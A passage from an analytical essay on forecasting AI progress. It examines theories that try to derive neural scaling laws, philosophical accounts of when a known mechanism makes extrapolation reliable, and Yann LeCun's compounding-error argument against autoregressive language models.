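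Forecasters who expect acceleration usually argue that AI systems will speed up AI research. Naam cites the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, as a group that still projects a rapid take-off fairly soon. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In the invented example, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would shorten the doubling time from 7 months to 5.3, because spending and hardware would grow as before. A lasting acceleration would require each improvement in the models to speed up research again. Some research work is also hard to check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

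## Theories that try to derive neural scaling laws

Forecasts that split AI progress into its inputs still use a fitted curve to convert compute into performance. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed several theories to explain such curves. They had reason to be careful, because an older and more rigorous theory of learning had led people to expect large neural networks to fail.

### The failure of the classical bounds

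Classical learning theory gives an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training data. This limit depends on how flexible the model is. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is how well models of a given kind can fit labels assigned by coin toss. If they can't fit random labels but do fit the real ones, they have probably found a genuine pattern and should also do well on new examples.

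In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this could explain why neural networks succeed. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, then trained the same networks again with every label replaced by a random one. The table gives the results for a network with 1.6 million parameters. Regularisation here means slightly altering the training pictures and penalising large parameters, both of which discourage memorising.

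| Labels | Regularisation | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | yes | 100% | 89% |
| Real | no | 100% | 86% |
| Random | no | 100% | 10% |

The network memorised the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Other networks did the same, even with pictures of pure noise. The Rademacher complexity of such networks is therefore close to its maximum, and the bound does not rule out any error rate on new examples. The last two rows differ only in their labels, so no measure that depends solely on the network and its training method can explain the difference between 86% and 10%.

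*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers whether the classical account could still hold if networks were simple in effect, despite their many parameters. They were not, because they fitted random labels, which a model that was simple in effect would have failed to do.

A bound that allows any error is still true when the error is small. The false forecast came from people who took a perfect fit to the training data as a sign that a model would do poorly on new data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's claim that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

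### Double descent

In the textbook view, a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model gains parameters. The error falls while the model learns real patterns, then rises as it begins to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues extended this curve to much larger models. They trained a simple two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of features it could combine. The error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the network could only just fit every training example. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

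At the peak, the network has essentially one way to fit the data exactly, and that fit is usually contorted. A larger network has many exact fits, and training finds the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve to ten points, a measure of the coefficients' size fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

The same thing happens when fitting polynomials to noisy points. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows that gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps, fits as much of the data as possible with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones mainly for the remainder. The outcome depends on whether this tendency suits the data, which can't be determined from the number of parameters.

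The U-shaped curve was therefore accurate within its range, and the mistake was to extrapolate it past the peak. Double descent doesn't explain neural scaling laws, though, because Belkin and colleagues expect an exact fit to need at least one parameter per data point, and Chinchilla had only one parameter for every 20 training tokens.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Photographs of a vase on a turntable, under a lamp with a dimmer switch, differ in only two ways, however many pixels they contain. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that natural data are similar, and lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw numbers suggest. If the surface has d dimensions, they predict that loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−α), with

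α ≈ 4/d

A rough calculation shows where the 4 comes from. If a network with N parameters can divide the surface into a number of patches proportional to N, the width of each patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the right answer follows a smooth curve and the network approximates it with a straight line across each patch, the error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d).

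Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data, training one network to reproduce the answers of another, called the teacher. This let them vary the dimension d, measure it separately and compare 4/d with the observed exponent. They report that the two agreed. They also ran tests on image classifiers and small language models. For language, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted would imply about 53 dimensions. Using the formula to predict that exponent would require measuring the dimension of text in some other way.

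The formula applies when data are plentiful. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues worked out what happens when data are limited. If the amount of data stays fixed while the model grows, the loss approaches a limit set by the data, and the gap to that limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the model's width. This exponent of 1 is the same for any data set. The exponent depends on the data only when the resource being increased is the scarce one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this second case matters more in practice, because developers keep increasing both model size and data.

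Bahri and colleagues also found that merging image categories into broader ones didn't change the exponents, but using different images or adding noise to the images changed them strongly. This fits the surface theory, because merging categories doesn't change the images or their dimension.

### Power-law spectra

Data vary much more in some directions than in others. In photographs, for example, overall brightness varies a great deal and fine texture much less. The list of these variances, from largest to smallest, is called a spectrum. Suppose the j-th direction adds an error proportional to j^(−(1+α)) until the model learns it, and a model with N features learns the first N directions. Adding up the errors from all the remaining directions gives approximately

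N^(−α)/α

The loss is therefore a power law in N because the spectrum is a power law in j.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied scaling laws in a random feature model, a network that trains only its last layer and leaves the rest random. They found that the number of features or the number of training examples, whichever is smaller, determines how far the power-law part of the spectrum extends. Model size and data should therefore have the same scaling exponent. Their simulated data had 5,000 underlying dimensions, so any power law in the simulation would have to end once the model had learned them all.

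Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added training time to a model of this kind. In their version, loss falls at different rates with training time and model size, and the best use of extra compute is to increase training steps faster than parameters. They describe this as consistent with recent observations. Under Hoffmann's published formula, the optimal number of tokens does grow slightly faster with compute than the number of parameters, with exponents of 0.54 and 0.46, but the corrected fit gives 0.49 for tokens and 0.51 for parameters.

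These derivations assume that the data already follow power laws. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) states that the unusual exponents in such models come from power laws in the inputs and in the function to be learned. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) works out how a power law in the inputs carries through random layers, but does not explain why the inputs follow one. The features in these theoretical models are also fixed, whereas language models learn theirs during training. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories apply to language models.

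### Skills, overlapping features and random graphs

Another theory explains scaling by the order in which a network learns skills. As Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) recount in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Eric Michaud and co-authors proposed in 2023 that data contain separate units of skill or knowledge, called quanta, whose frequencies fall as a power of their rank, as word frequencies do under Zipf's law. Suppose the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and a network with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N. If it learns the most common ones first, the shares for the skills it lacks add up to the same sum as before, and loss falls as N^(−α).

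The theory treats data differently from the spectral theory. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it can learn from D tokens is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). Loss then falls with data at the smaller exponent α/(1+α). The network could learn a single skill suddenly while its average loss fell smoothly, which would fit the abrupt rises in scores on some tests. The power law would end if the data set had no more rare skills to learn. Mathematicians have proved versions of the theory for several simplified tasks, but researchers have no agreed list of language skills to count.

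In 2025, Liu and co-authors showed that a power law can also arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If these overlaps cause most of the loss, the loss falls as 1/m, regardless of how common each feature is. When developers make a network deeper in proportion to its width, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to the exponent of 0.348 in the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula. The match depends on depth growing with width, because the exponent would be one half if depth stayed fixed. A network with as many dimensions as features could represent each in its own direction, and this source of loss would disappear.

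In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli and co-authors trained networks on random walks, in which a walker moves between the points of a graph along randomly chosen links. The network predicts the next point. Loss followed a power law even when the data contained no obvious one. This experimental finding weakens any theory that requires a power law in the data. Researchers who find such a law in text still have to show that it causes the scaling law.

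### An exponent from two statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory is the most specific so far. It applies when a model is large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of training text limits its performance. It starts from how much of the preceding text the model can make use of.

A name at the start of a story makes the same name a little more likely fifty tokens later. The effect is weak, and a model needs many stories to distinguish it from chance. The theory uses two measurements of this kind:

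- The exponent β describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. The correlation is proportional to n^(−β).
- The exponent γ describes how much earlier text helps. When a reader knows the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next one lies above its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).

In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√D. The model can detect a real correlation only where n^(−β) is larger than this, which is true up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is proportional to the distance raised to the power −γ. Combining the two steps gives a loss proportional to D^(−α), with

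α = γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained models on increasingly large subsets and fitted the exponent directly.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
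| Fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points (8 for WikiText) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable constants. WikiText is the less demanding test because its predicted range is wide. At an exponent of 0.141, halving the loss above the floor requires about 140 times as much text, compared with 65 times or 390 times at the two ends of the predicted range.

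For TinyStories, the fitted exponent declines from about 0.186 to 0.162 as the fit includes larger subsets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a decline once the useful distance approaches the longest passage the model can read. However, their formula describes the loss above a floor, while they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the total loss, both for γ and for the final exponent. Neglecting a floor in this way would also make the fitted exponent decline.

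The phrase "no free parameters" also needs qualification. The researchers could not measure γ by counting long sequences of tokens, because nearly every long sequence occurs only once, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models, using the largest data set available. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But on WikiText only the first three points had settled enough to use. For β on WikiText, they fitted distances only up to about 32 tokens, because the correlations fade at a different rate beyond that. Fitting other ranges would have given a different predicted exponent.

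A more detailed test is to plot the loss separately for each amount of preceding text. If the theory is right, rescaling these curves with β and γ should make them coincide, and for most models they nearly did. The exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best with a β of about 0.65. With that value, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, well above the fitted one. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this.

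The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the text within its reach. This assumption held in a test of a small model on TinyStories. It is expected to fail for shallow networks, whose loss would then decrease more slowly than the formula predicts.

All the models tested had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can process passages of more than 100,000 tokens. With TinyStories' value of β, ten times more text extends the useful distance 3.7 times. Extending it from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text, but nobody knows whether the same β would apply over that range.

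There is already evidence that the slope of the learning curve on WikiText would not stay constant. If correlations between tokens fade at a different rate beyond 32 tokens, the theory implies that the slope will change once a model has enough data to use context from that far back. Researchers could predict this change from the statistics of the text before it appeared in any training run, which they couldn't do with a purely fitted curve.

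### What it means that several theories give the same curve

These theories all predict a power law, so the observed power law is weak evidence for any one of them. Kepler had the same problem when several curves fitted the orbit of Mars. Some of the theories may also express the same idea in different terms. Bahri and colleagues show that the surface and spectral theories give the same result for very wide networks. The sum over unlearned skills is also identical to the sum over unlearned directions.

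Comparing the parameter and data exponents is a better test of the theories. If the number of features or skills grows in proportion to N, the spectral theory gives equal exponents, while the skills theory gives a smaller exponent for data. The table compares both predictions with published fits.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Data exponent, spectral theory | Data exponent, skills theory | Data exponent, fitted |
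|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Hoffmann's data, refitted | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

The published Hoffmann constants are closer to the skills theory's predictions, while the refitted ones are closer to the spectral theory's. Both sets of constants come from the same training runs, and a fault in the fitting program accounts for much of the difference. A theorist relying on the published constants in 2022 could have rejected the better theory.

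Few of the theories have predicted a scaling exponent from independent measurements. The spectral and skills theories take a power law as an input, and its exponent determines the one they predict. Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension separately, but their predictions clearly succeeded only on artificial data. Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to an independent prediction for real text, although they don't describe registering it before they trained the models. Like Einstein's calculation for Mercury, their result explained a known number without adjustment, but Einstein's was much more precise. Simon and colleagues cite the Cagnetta result as progress but conclude that no framework can reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic settings.

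### Choosing settings for wider networks

One theory already makes extrapolation more reliable without predicting any scaling exponent. It gives developers a rule for transferring the learning rate from a small model to one that is too expensive to tune.

The form of the rule follows from a simple argument. With random starting weights, the signals reaching a unit partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of their number n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, and the effects of these changes on the sum reinforce one another. If the optimiser changes every weight by a fixed amount, the sum changes in proportion to n. In a network 16 times wider, the old learning rate would therefore change each sum 16 times too much, and engineers would have to divide the rate by 16.

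Greg Yang and co-authors worked out such rules for whole networks. They wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers keep training from stalling or blowing up as the width tends to infinity. With these powers, the network's internal features either stay at their random starting values, as in the random feature model, or change as the network learns. The rules that make the features change are called the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

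In a test on transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased when the models followed the usual rules, but stayed almost the same with μP. A developer can therefore tune a narrow model with little compute and use the same constants for a wide one. This removes one common reason that large runs miss their predicted loss.

The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works at practical widths. For it to work, the best settings have to stabilise quickly as width grows, and researchers have only partial evidence about why they do. Similar rules now exist for depth, but those for other kinds of growth, such as adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model, are less settled.

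### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues present μP as part of a larger programme called learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training that predicts averages such as the loss rather than individual parameters. They compare it with the physics of gases, which does not track each molecule. Their ten open problems include predicting scaling exponents from the data and the architecture. They expect such a theory to solve problems of this kind within a decade.

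One of their examples of the kind of result they want concerns the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises around the current parameters. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η, the steepest curvature usually increases during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays there. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is larger than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the parameters can't settle. Later work explained how the resulting oscillations push the network towards flatter regions. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

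Critics of learning mechanics reply that it has mostly explained results experimenters already had, and that engineers who train large language models have found little use for it. They accept μP as an exception, but point out that engineers could have found similar rules by experiment or from a much simpler model. Learning mechanics also doesn't try to explain which procedures a particular network has learned, so critics think even a successful version would fall short of a theory of deep learning.

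The first criticism matters most for forecasting. A theory that explains known curves can still be valuable, as Newton's was, but it must also predict something that nobody has fitted. The last criticism matters much less, since a forecaster can predict a larger model's loss without knowing how the model does arithmetic. Simon and colleagues reply to doubters that today's networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap, and that other sciences took decades to develop.

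Some researchers conclude from the limited success so far that the missing part is a theory of data. The random-label experiment supports them, because changing only the labels cut a network's accuracy on new pictures from 86% to 10%. But the architecture matters too. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a plainer network with slightly more parameters on the real labels, also without regularisation. It too fitted the training pictures perfectly, but it classified only 52% of the new ones correctly.

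## When knowledge of the mechanism makes a forecast more reliable

Developers can't yet use theory to predict a scaling law's exponent for a new training recipe, so forecasters mostly rely on how long the fitted laws have held. How strongly that record supports a forecast depends on assumptions that a theory can replace.

### The odds from a record alone

A rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a record into a probability. Suppose a law has held over n orders of magnitude, and a forecaster treats each one as a trial that the law had the same unknown chance p of passing. The forecaster starts with a uniform prior, which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of passing n trials in a row is the average of pⁿ over all those values, or 1/(n + 1). For n + k trials it is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that a law which has passed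 n trials will pass k more:

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

A law that has held for seven orders of magnitude therefore has a chance of 8/11, or 73%, of holding for three more.

The choice of unit matters little here. Seven orders of magnitude are about 23 doublings and three are about 10, so counting in doublings gives 24/34, or 71%, instead of 73%. The prior matters more. A uniform prior implies that every law almost certainly breaks eventually, because the formula approaches zero as k grows. A forecaster who began with even odds that the law never breaks, and otherwise used the uniform prior, would get 97%.

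The weakest assumption is that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order and position make no difference. Suppose a chemist has confirmed that pressure times volume is constant for a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K, from 100 million litres down to 10. The formula gives an 80% chance that the law will hold for two more orders of magnitude, whether the chemist expands the gas to 10 billion litres or compresses it to 0.1 litres. But the law becomes more accurate as the gas expands, while at 0.1 litres it predicts 3.7 times the true pressure. A chemist who knew van der Waals's b, the volume that the molecules make unavailable, could have predicted that the law would fail under compression rather than expansion.

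A theory can thus replace one vague probability with a high one in some directions and a low one in others. Sometimes very little theory is enough. Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their scaling laws contradicted each other at large scale, which was enough to show that at least one had to fail.

### Invariance under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), calls a generalisation invariant if it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. The most important of these changes are interventions. Woodward defines an intervention on X as an outside process that changes X in such a way that any change in another variable, Y, comes entirely from the change in X. Training a model with the same recipe but ten times the parameters is close to an intervention on model size.

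Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can hold within one domain and have exceptions outside it. Hitchcock and Woodward count a fitted equation for a plant's height as explanatory because it shows how the height depends on water and fertiliser. But the equation holds over a much narrower range of conditions than a fundamental law of physics, and it would fail if the plant were given enough water to drown it.

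Woodward's account doesn't require a mechanism, since researchers can establish invariance by experiment. They have done so for neural scaling laws within the fitted range. But an extrapolation concerns conditions under which nobody has intervened yet. A theory helps there if scientists have tested its parts more widely than the law itself. Physicists had learned from many experiments, not only those on transistors, how heat spreads electrons' energies, so Dennard and his colleagues could rely on the 60-millivolt limit for transistors that nobody had built.

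Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, adds that the parts of a mechanism are modular, so someone could in principle change how one part behaves without changing the others. A forecaster can therefore work out the effect of a partial redesign, such as a new transistor insulator that leaves the 60-millivolt limit unchanged.

Nancy Cartwright objects that some theorems about causation use the word "invariance" so broadly that it no longer seems natural. She mainly credits Woodward with drawing attention to the property the word refers to in those theorems. A forecaster can avoid much of the confusion by specifying the change under which a law is supposed to hold. For example, a neural scaling law may still hold for a larger model but fail with a new tokeniser.

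### Cartwright, Osiander and Duhem

Cartwright is better known for criticizing fundamental theories. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), she argued that phenomenological laws describe the world more truly than fundamental ones. The law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. But two protons also repel each other electrically, about 10³⁶ times as strongly as gravity attracts them. The law therefore gives the wrong force between two protons, and it is strictly true only when no other force acts. The usual reply is that the law gives gravity's contribution, which physicists add to the contributions of other forces, but Cartwright denied that these component forces are real.

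A forecaster doesn't have to settle that question, because the sum of the forces gives the right answer either way, as long as it includes every force that matters. Le Verrier was right to add the pull of an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain the orbit of Uranus, but he was wrong to add another, Vulcan, to explain the orbit of Mercury.

Carbon dioxide supports Cartwright's view, since Span and Wagner's fitted equation describes it much better than van der Waals's theory does. But her argument is about description, and an equation that is truer within its fitted range is not necessarily more reliable outside it. Span and Wagner could not estimate their equation's error outside that range.

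An older view is that a theory can forecast well without being true. Historians attribute the unsigned preface of Copernicus's 1543 book to the theologian Andreas Osiander. In it, he wrote that an astronomer may invent any hypotheses he likes, provided they let him calculate the planets' motions "for the past and for the future too", in the translation that Inference quotes.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem defended a similar position in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He held that a theory is a system of mathematical propositions that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible, but does not explain them. Two years later he wrote that logic had been on Osiander's side rather than Kepler's.

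The longitudes from Ptolemy's tables support Osiander, but his view gives no reason to trust a formula in new conditions. Duhem recognised this difficulty and was impressed by theories that predict a law before anybody has observed it, such as Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson deduced from it that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Duhem took such successes as a sign that a theory's order reflects a real order in nature, although he thought that physics could never prove it. Even on Duhem's view, then, successful predictions can give some reason to trust a theory beyond the data.

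### Universality

In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Robert Batterman examined a different kind of theory, one that explains why some patterns don't depend on most details of the mechanism. Physicists call this universality. For example, just below a fluid's critical temperature, the difference in density between its liquid and vapour shrinks as a power of the distance to that temperature. The exponent is about 0.33 for fluids as different as carbon dioxide and xenon, and certain magnets have the same exponent for their magnetisation.

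Just below a fluid's critical temperature, the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour is proportional to a power of the distance below that temperature. Van der Waals's equation gives an exponent of 0.5, whatever the values of its constants a and b, but the measured exponent is about 0.33. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, about 4 degrees below its critical temperature, the difference is 410 kg per cubic metre. Extrapolating from there to 1 degree below gives about 205 with an exponent of 0.5 and about 260 with the measured exponent.

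In the 1970s, physicists obtained the correct exponent from a theory that uses less information about the molecules. Their method, renormalisation, was to average the substance over larger and larger blocks and track which features still affected the result. The shape of the molecules and the exact force between them stop affecting it, while the number of dimensions of space and a few symmetries still do. Batterman argues that such an explanation works by showing which details a physicist can ignore.

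If neural scaling laws are universal in this sense, their exponents depend on only a few features of the data or training method, and developers could carry an exponent over from one training recipe to another. When Hestness and colleagues changed the optimiser, the curve shifted but its exponent barely changed, which fits this idea. But exponents differ widely between images, speech and text, so any universality could hold only within a class of similar data.

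If developers already knew the exponent, they would still need small runs to measure the floor and the height of the curve, but they could measure both much more precisely. In the earlier example, four measurements with random errors of 0.2% left the floor anywhere between 1.5 and 1.9. With a known exponent, the same measurements would fix the floor to within about 0.03.

Universality would also make it hard to infer the curve's causes, since many mechanisms would produce the same curve. It would not guarantee that the curve continues, either. Fluids share an exponent only close to the critical point, and their differences matter farther away.

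### LeCun's compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's chief AI scientist until he left the company, has used a mechanism to forecast the limits of language models. Current language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time and base each choice on the tokens already written. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, lets e be the probability that a token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

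P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

He concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The slide gives no value for e. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens if e were 1%, and about every 700 if it were 0.1%.

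LeCun called one of the assumptions, the independence of errors, "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). His slides for a September 2025 seminar also included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In posts copied on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can reduce e but denied that it can eliminate the problem.

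Fridman suggested that a model might return to the truth because true statements are common in its training data. LeCun disagreed. He said developers could perhaps cover 80% of the questions people ask by training on good answers, but those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and a model can fail completely on the rest.

### The assumptions behind the formula

Miranda identifies three assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Independence matters less than LeCun's caveat suggests. If e is the chance that a token makes the answer incorrect when all the earlier tokens were acceptable, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the (1 − e) terms even if errors are not independent. The predicted collapse comes from keeping e constant. For example, if e were 1/(i + 1)² at the i-th token, the chance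 of a correct answer would never fall below one half.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that e varies greatly because errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and the preceding text constrain the rest. With k key tokens, the formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If ten key tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of error and the others each have a chance of one in 100,000, the whole answer is correct about 90% of the time. If every token had a 1% chance of error, the whole answer would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

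This reply is weaker than it looks, because all of the improvement comes from a lower average error rate. A uniform rate with the same average would also give 90%. Separating the key tokens changes the forecast for longer answers only if key tokens make up a smaller share of those answers. They may not, since a proof that is twice as long may well contain twice as many difficult steps.

Allowing for recovery changes the forecast more. Miranda proposes testing a model that is either on track or off track. At each step, it has a chance e of going off track if it is on track, and a chance r of getting back on track if it is off. The chance of being on track then levels off at r/(r + e) instead of falling to zero.

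| Error rate per token | Recovery rate per token | On track after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | none | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Language models sometimes recover from their own errors. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant doubts that this solves the general problem. Recovery is easier with an external check, such as a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof and lets the system go back and try again.

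Some newer papers still assume that a model cannot recover from an error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the model's inability to take back an early error as the main structural weakness. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an error, although it allows researchers to judge a program by whether it passes its tests. By that standard, later tokens can undo an error in Python, where a later definition of a function replaces an earlier, faulty one and can make a failing program work.

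Mathematical results suggest that the compounding of errors is real but not inevitable. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) attributes the problem to how models generate text, since a sufficiently expressive model could in principle represent any distribution of texts one token at a time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the amplification of errors is avoidable in principle, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only so far when no model of the chosen type can match the true distribution exactly.

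### The record since 2024, and LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun's 2024 slides also listed things that autoregressive language models are not good for, including factual and consistent answers, "reasoning, planning, math", and using tools such as search engines and calculators. In *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. By his own account, then, the entry on mathematics is out of date. The entry on tools is too, because AI agents now routinely search the web and run programs.

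Factual errors have lasted longer, but compounding isn't needed to explain them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains them without relying on next-word prediction. In one of its examples, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains one D. An answer that short leaves almost no room for errors to build up.

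The strongest evidence against a constant e comes from chain of thought, in which a model writes many more tokens than its answer needs. If every token carried the same risk of an unrecoverable error, the extra tokens would make answers worse. In a September 2026 keynote, published in Chinese as Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun himself described chain of thought as a way to compensate for the lack of reasoning within a single step.

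The shape of LeCun's curve has some support when the model is held fixed. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explains much of METR's data. But the growth in METR's time horizons implies that this chance has fallen steeply from one model to the next. LeCun's formula is consistent with this, because he allowed for training to reduce e. The formula doesn't determine how fast e will fall, so a forecaster in 2024 would have needed a fitted trend to predict that.

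LeCun's main argument in 2026 is different. He told Wired that language models "are becoming really good at generating code", as quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, but he denies that they will lead to human-level intelligence. In a debate reported by The Decoder, his central objection was that predicting discrete tokens works for language but not for the physical world, which is continuous and has too many possible futures to list. His company, AMI, is building "world models" that predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form. Newspapers still connect him with the argument about compounding errors. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* gives it as a reason for his view but doesn't quote him on it.

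### Measured parameters, completeness and advance predictions

Mechanistic knowledge is most useful when somebody has measured its parameters independently of the forecast, as with van der Waals's b and the 60-millivolt limit. Nobody had measured LeCun's e, so almost any result was compatible with the formula. If an agent succeeds half the time at a task that takes a million tokens, for example, a supporter of the formula can conclude that e is about one in 1.4 million.

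His comparison between children and language models also shows how much a result can depend on a rough estimate. In 2024 he estimated that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second to a child's brain, and calculated that a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data as a language model. In the 2026 keynote he used 1 byte a second and a larger body of text, which made the two amounts about equal. He still concluded that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. That conclusion may be right, but the calculation adds little support for it if he draws it from such different results.

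A real mechanism can also mislead if the account omits an opposing one. The classical bounds on learning left out training's tendency to find smooth solutions, and the compounding argument left out recovery from errors. Forecasters can rarely prove that an account is complete, but they can test whether it explains the effect at its present size. In 2024, somebody could have measured how often a model succeeded at answers of different lengths and compared the results with (1 − e)ⁿ. Miranda was still proposing such a test in May 2026 and reported no results.

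Predictions made in advance are another check. LeCun's 2024 list was useful because it named abilities that others could test. His claim that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence is harder to check. A robot clearing a dinner table, or learning to drive in 20 hours, could serve as a test if he also specified a date and how much of the robot's software may be a language model.
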